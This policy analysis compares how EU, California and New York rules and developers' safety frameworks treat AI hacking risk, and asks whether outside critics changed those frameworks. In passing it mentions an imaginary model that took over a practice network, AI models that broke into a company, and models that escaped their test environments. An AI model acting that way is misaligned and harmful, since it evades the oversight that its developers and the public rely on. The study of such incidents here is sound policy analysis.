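The European rules also take account of marginal risk. The Code exempts a model from its security requirements if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Kimi K3's weak results matter in Europe too, because the companies with the best hacking models will find it hard to use this exemption as long as downloadable models lag well behind at hacking.

The benefit to the public is less certain. A signatory sends its framework and its reports on individual models to the AI Office, but it only has to publish summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risk. The AI Office could tell a company that its cyber tier was too high without anyone outside learning of it. The Office has been able to impose fines only since 2 August 2026.

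California's SB 53, by contrast, requires more public disclosure and less review. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework, follow it, and explain how they define the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. If they change the framework in an important way, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Only the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty.

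SB 53 defines catastrophic risk from hacking narrowly. A single incident must contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, and the model must have carried out the cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal uses a model as an assistant throughout probably falls outside that definition, however much the model helps. Yet one of the two main dangers that developers' own cyber thresholds address is that a model could help people with little expertise carry out attacks.

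New York's Governor had the state's RAISE Act rewritten to follow California's law before she signed it in December 2025. The version legislators passed had allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. New York will require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. New York is also setting up an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers.

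California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion earns in less than half an hour. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. A company in California may worry more about being caught breaking a public promise than about the fine.

If the developer of Heron, the imaginary model that took over a practice network, had signed the European Code, it would have to put Heron in a cyber tier, decide whether the risk was acceptable, and give the AI Office its reasons. In California, the developer would have to do whatever its own published framework promised for such a model. A developer that had promised little could comply quite easily, which gives developers some reason to write cautious, vague commitments.

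### Anthropic's two frameworks

On 19 December 2025 Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out such a plan. The framework covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and sorts models into tiers for each risk. It also covers protecting model weights and responding to safety incidents.

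The March 2026 version has two cyber tiers, one for meaningful assistance and one for completely autonomous operations. Anthropic's announcement of the framework does not describe the tiers or list the safeguards for each, so readers can't tell from it how much more the company must do when a model moves from the first tier to the second.

The autonomous tier resembles California's definition of a catastrophic cyberattack. The assistance tier goes further than California requires, but it fits the European Code, which covers models that make attacks easier for people. Anthropic intended the framework to meet California's SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", so it may have had the Code in mind too.

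Anthropic's voluntary RSP is less demanding on hacking than the compliance framework, and the gap widened when Anthropic deleted the watch list in February 2026. This is unexpected, because Anthropic described the RSP as what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it.

In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 because it meant that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". Anthropic could drop hacking from its RSP without giving a reason, but if it dropped the cyber tiers from its compliance framework, California would require it to publish a justification within 30 days.

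It is less clear how far the state could enforce those tiers. Anthropic could argue that a promise about models helping human hackers concerns a risk outside the law's definition. The promise about fully autonomous operations would be easier to enforce.

Outsiders have said little about the compliance framework, and little of that concerns the cyber tiers. One early reader was surprised that Anthropic had separated its legal compliance from the RSP, and annoyed that the company's website made the document hard to download or copy. SaferAI left the framework out of its scores, and the AI Safety Index's panel did not grade it separately from the RSP.

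Anthropic's proposals for federal law have also changed. The proposal it summarised in December 2025 would have required developers to publish how they handle serious risks, and its examples were weapons of mass destruction and misaligned AI systems acting on their own. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal included hacking, which was not among the earlier examples.

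## Did outside criticism change later frameworks?

Public criticism seems to have had little effect on how frameworks treat cyber risk. Some companies changed their rules in ways that critics had wanted, but new laws, real attacks and more capable models explain most of those changes at least as well. Anthropic has credited its readers with two small improvements to its Responsible Scaling Policy, neither about cyber risk. The clearest outside influence came before there was a framework to rate, from organisations that suggested having one or helped to write it.

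### What counts as influence

Suppose a rating organisation criticises the developer of Heron, the imaginary model that took over a practice network, for having no cyber threshold, and the developer adds one six months later. The rater deserves credit only if the complaint came early enough to affect the revision, the revision addresses that specific complaint, and there is some reason to think the developer would not have made the change anyway.

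The last condition is the hardest to meet. In those six months the developer's models may have become better at hacking, someone may have used AI to break into real companies, a legislature may have passed a law, or a competitor may have published a cyber threshold that was easy to copy.

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer listens to the rater, and that a developer who listens will add the threshold 90% of the time. If a developer who ignores the rater would add it only 10% of the time, seeing the new threshold should raise the observer's estimate from 50% to 90%. But if a new law would lead even a developer who ignores the rater to add it 80% of the time, the estimate should rise only to 53%.

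A developer's statement would help show whether outside criticism changed its framework, though companies have reasons to be selective about which criticism they acknowledge. A company can easily thank a reader for spotting an unclear sentence, but it could be embarrassed to admit that a watchdog was right about a dangerous model. Its silence therefore does not prove that it ignored its critics.

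SaferAI published its first ratings 13 days before Anthropic released version 2.0 of its RSP, which left very little time for the ratings to change a policy that the board has to approve. Anthropic attributed the changes largely to its own experience. After a year under the old policy, it had concluded that it needed more flexibility and a better way to track its compliance.

### The criticisms and what came next

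The table lists the main criticisms relevant to cyber risk and the next revision of each framework criticized. "Towards" and "away" mean that the revised text moved closer to or further from what the critics wanted.

| Date | Criticism | Next revision | Direction on cyber | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Center for AI Policy: Meta's "uniquely enable" is unclear | Newer framework, after January 2026 | Towards | Unclear |
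| July 2025 | SaferAI: weak risk management at all twelve companies, including Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | Away | No clear justification, according to Stelling and colleagues |
| August 2025 | AI Lab Watch: xAI dropped its example cyber limits | Framework of 30 December 2025 | No change | Compliance with California's law |
| December 2025 | SaferAI: Anthropic gave too little reason for its treatment of cyber | RSP 3.0, February 2026 | Away | General reasons, none about cyber |
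| February 2026 | Midas Project: OpenAI skipped safeguards that its High level required | Rewrite reported in August 2026 | Unclear | An attack by its models, and a more capable model |
| March 2026 | Williams and Freund: Anthropic dropped cyber without explanation | RSP 3.1, April 2026 | No change | Readers found other passages unclear |
| July 2026 | AI Safety Index: Anthropic should set numerical thresholds | None by 2 December 2026 | None | None |

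Meta is the only company in the table whose wording clearly changed in the direction its critics wanted. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each changed theirs in the opposite direction at least once.

### Anthropic and its readers

Readers' influence on version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy is well documented. That version came out 37 days after version 3.0, and Anthropic wrote on its policy page that readers had pointed out two areas where the policy's language could be clearer.

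Anthropic clarified two points in its policy. The first was the threshold for automated AI research. Readers could not tell whether it meant that AI progress as a whole had doubled in speed or only that researchers had become twice as productive. Anthropic said it meant overall progress. It also made explicit that it could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require a pause.

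This meets all three conditions: the comments came before the new wording, the wording addresses them, and Anthropic gave them as the reason for it. But the readers had asked for very little, and neither change committed Anthropic to a new test or safeguard. The company said neither significantly altered the policy's substance.

Anthropic did not answer Williams and Freund's point about cyber in version 3.1 or in any of the three versions since, though it could have done so in a sentence. Perhaps nobody there thought the point was important, since Williams and Freund had raised it only briefly.

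The changelog at the end of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does not mention that outside readers contributed to version 3.1. It attributes that version's new research threshold to "further discussion". It also attributes July's revision of the threshold to issues that came up in discussion, without specifying with whom.

Anthropic usually gives reasons for its changes, including unpopular ones, which makes it more noticeable that it gave no reason for dropping cyber. In 2024 it explained that it had downgraded self-replication from a threshold to a checkpoint because it no longer thought that level of ability called for stricter safeguards. In July 2026 it explained why it would guarantee unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of to all staff with regular clearance.

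Anthropic named no outside critic when it announced version 3.0 of its policy. It gave three reasons for the restructuring: it had often been unsure whether its models had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone.

Anthropic gave biological weapons as its example of an unclear threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Anthropic kept its thresholds for biological weapons despite this uncertainty but deleted the cyber category, so uncertainty about test results cannot explain why it treated the two differently.

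In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published the same day as Anthropic's rewrite, Holden Karnofsky wrote that he expected the move away from binding commitments to upset some people. He added that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if its competitors did not make similar ones. The company had evidently considered that objection and disagreed with it, but there is no similar evidence that it considered the objection about cyber.

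A separate Anthropic document did move closer to the critics' position. In December 2025, less than two weeks before California's law took effect, the company published its compliance framework, which covers cyber offence. Critics may have helped bring that law about, but so did companies. According to Anthropic, the principles behind voluntary frameworks, including its own, informed early AI policy. The law is enough to explain the framework's cyber tiers, whoever influenced it.

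### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks during SaferAI's study, so Stelling and colleagues could score the old and new versions against the same criteria. They found that both companies had weakened some commitments without clear justification. The last column below, which is not part of SaferAI's comparison, gives the likely consequence for cyber risk.

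| Company | Earlier version | Later version | Consequence for cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Two cyber thresholds with quantitative benchmarks | One shared definition | Outsiders find it harder to tell when a model has crossed the threshold |
| Google DeepMind | Monitoring after release uses misuse incidents, further testing and updated threat models | "Post-market monitoring", with no details | No stated way of noticing that hackers are using a model |
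| Google DeepMind | No allowance for competitors' risk | Marginal risk relative to competitors can help justify a release | A competitor's release could make its own easier to justify |
| Google DeepMind | Three named oversight bodies | An "appropriate governance function" | Outsiders cannot tell who accepted the risk |
| xAI | Outside red teams will test safeguards | Outside red teams may see unredacted publications | No promised outside test of protections against hacking |
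| xAI | Will notify law enforcement immediately of an imminent threat | May notify law enforcement | No promised warning of a serious attack |

Google DeepMind merged its two cyber thresholds into one broad definition. This did not necessarily make the company less careful, because the new definition may cover everything the old two did. But the change also replaced benchmarks with the phrase "sufficient uplift", which SaferAI then criticised as vague.

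Google DeepMind made these changes about two months after SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, and xAI made its changes ten months after SaferAI gave it a zero. If ratings reliably pushed companies towards more specific promises, these revisions should have contained them. The ratings may have prevented even weaker wording, though nobody could tell whether they did from the published versions.

Google DeepMind may have been copying its competitors when it added the provision on marginal risk. By September 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all had provisions that took competitors' models into account.

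Stelling and colleagues object that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has simply retreated from its commitments unless it publishes its reasons for the change. They do not assume that the companies became less safe. A developer may have strengthened its internal procedures while simplifying its public document, or learned that an old commitment was badly designed.

xAI revised its framework again on 30 December 2025, four months after AI Lab Watch had criticised the loss of its cyber limits. It changed almost nothing about hacking, and still set no limit on any cyber test. xAI said that it planned to add thresholds for more benchmarks, but did not say which or when.

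xAI's additions mostly concerned California's law. xAI stated that the framework complied with the law, quoted its definition of catastrophic risk in a footnote, and said it would focus particularly on requests that posed such a risk. The law took effect two days later, which explains both the additions and their timing.

xAI also kept the discretionary wording that had lowered its SaferAI score. It "may" give outside red teams unredacted publications "as necessities dictate", and "may" contact law enforcement if it decides that this is warranted. SaferAI's comparison of the two earlier versions came out no earlier than that December, so xAI had little or no time to respond to it. The wording is particularly unfortunate for cyber, because xAI justifies relying on its basic refusal policy by citing outside assessments that it does not promise to repeat.

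### Meta and OpenAI

Meta's framework is the one most likely to have changed in response to outside criticism. The Center for AI Policy complained that the phrase "uniquely enable" was unclear, and Meta later asked whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a harmful scenario.

But Meta's new phrase also resembles California's law, which covers the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to a catastrophe. Meta had to comply with that law from January 2026, while the advocacy group's blog post was not binding. The critics may have influenced the new wording, but the law explains it at least as well.

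The effect of outside criticism is harder to judge in OpenAI's case because several possible causes coincided. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after Astra neared the Critical cyber threshold. The same day, OpenAI cited the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence about Astra as signs that risks were growing.

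Critics had been asking OpenAI to explain its Critical level for only a few weeks, and they had started because of the attack. The timing therefore cannot show whether OpenAI was responding to the critics or to the attack itself.

The Midas Project complained in February, before the attack, but OpenAI had already promised in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card to clarify the disputed wording. The complaint probably did not cause the promise, though it may have made the promise harder to forget.

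Critics can also be right without influencing what a company does. In February, The Midas Project called for safeguards against misaligned models. OpenAI's own models later broke into another company, and by August OpenAI was monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. The break-in is a likelier reason for the monitoring than The Midas Project's warning.

When OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September, it described the threshold as the ability to find unknown flaws and develop exploits "across many well-protected systems" without step-by-step human guidance. It left out the requirement that the exploits be "of all severity levels", which Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project had said OpenAI could cite to deny that a model was Critical. Leaving the phrase out of an announcement does not amend the framework, but if OpenAI removed it from the framework too, Johnston could reasonably claim some of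 the credit.

### Outsiders who helped write the rules

SaferAI's influence on G42 is much easier to establish, because Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. However, this does not show that a company will change its policy because of a bad score.

The disclosure does not identify the passages SaferAI worked on, so the size of its effect on G42's treatment of hacking is also unclear. G42 scored 38% on governance, second only to Anthropic, but 18% on risk analysis and evaluation, the dimension that includes capability thresholds. If SaferAI's help accounts for G42's better marks, it affected committees and audits more than thresholds.

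METR had a larger influence by coming up with the idea behind the first framework, Anthropic's. Much of the idea's later spread came from imitation. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own, although Google DeepMind took about eight months.

People who advise a company before it publishes its framework can influence it more easily than later critics can, because the company has no public position to defend and needs to write something anyway. Later critics are asking it to admit to a gap, and perhaps to accept a rule that could delay its next product.

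### Changes in practice

Anthropic has changed its practice on hacking much more than its policy. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) says that the company's generally available models have "conservative cyber safeguards that block most cyber work". Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access, with fewer restrictions and more advanced abilities. The RSP doesn't require the safeguards or the access program.

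Critics of the missing threshold might welcome these restrictions, but they cannot easily take credit for them. Anthropic's stated reason for them was that attackers and defenders use the same skills. The company had also written in version 2.1 of its RSP that it might give customers different levels of access to models with advanced hacking ability. By October 2026 it had far more capable models to restrict, so its earlier plan and the models' progress are enough to explain the programme.

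Another change more closely matches an earlier complaint. In 2024, a METR staff member said that companies were reluctant to give outside auditors access. In November 2026, Johnson reported that Anthropic had placed evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture inside the company with "employee-like access" to its models.

Anthropic's new arrangement addresses METR's earlier criticism. But Anthropic announced it after a summer in which models from several companies had escaped their test environments, and less than a month after US elections in which, according to Johnson, a voter backlash against AI had played a large part. The escapes may have influenced the decision more than two years of argument did.

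### What research on ratings suggests

SaferAI argues that public assessments can improve companies' behaviour through their reputations, especially where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators, but the evidence it cites is thin. Of the four works that Stelling and colleagues cite in support, two are about how a company's social record helps it attract employees and one is about naming and shaming corporate offenders. The fourth, a study of sexual activity and contraceptive knowledge among adolescents in Nigeria, was presumably cited by mistake.

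The sources on hiring support only part of the argument. A company with a poor reputation may struggle to recruit, but it could pay more or improve its publicity without changing its safety policy. Stelling and colleagues themselves warn that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for the sake of their reputations.

Research on other industries gives more direct support. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Chatterji and Toffel studied how several hundred companies responded to environmental ratings. Companies with poor initial ratings later improved their environmental performance more than others. The difference came mainly from companies in highly regulated industries and companies that could improve cheaply.

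That result fits the limited evidence from AI. Anthropic quickly made two clarifications that were very easy to make, and Anthropic and xAI published new documents when a law was about to take effect. Adopting a cyber threshold is much harder, because the company may later have to hold back a profitable model.

Such a study would be hard to repeat on frontier AI developers. Chatterji and Toffel could compare ratings with pollution, a separate measure of performance. SaferAI's scores measure only how well the frameworks meet its own criteria, so a company could raise its score without reducing any risk.

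There are also very few companies to study. If ratings had no effect and each of twelve companies' scores was equally likely to rise or fall, nine or more would still rise about 7% of the time. That calculation assumes that the companies change independently, but a single law can lead several to revise their frameworks in the same month.

### Why a change in score proves little

Meta's SaferAI score rose from 14% in October 2024 to 22% in July 2025, but the rise may not have been a response to the first rating. Meta published its first framework in February 2025, and it had promised to do so at the Seoul summit in May 2024, before SaferAI had rated any company. xAI's score rose from zero for much the same reason. Both companies had far more room to rise than to fall, so some improvement was likely even without the ratings.

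In 2025, SaferAI narrowed its ratings to cover only frameworks, so its newer scores are hard to compare with those from 2024. Stelling and colleagues say they keep their method fixed, which should make future comparisons more reliable.

The scores are too coarse to show the change critics wanted on cyber. Adding a cyber threshold would probably have raised Anthropic's overall SaferAI score by about one point, and the score moved about that much in late 2025 without any change to the policy. Anthropic's framework grade in the AI Safety Index rose over the period in which the company deleted cyber from its RSP.

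SaferAI's detailed comments would allow a better test of its influence than its total scores. It published a suggested improvement for each of its 780 marks, so a researcher could check which suggestions companies later adopted. The most informative suggestions would be those that no law required and no competitor had already adopted, particularly if a company used SaferAI's wording or gave its reasons. This would rule out two of the main alternative explanations, though the company might still have thought of the same improvement by itself.
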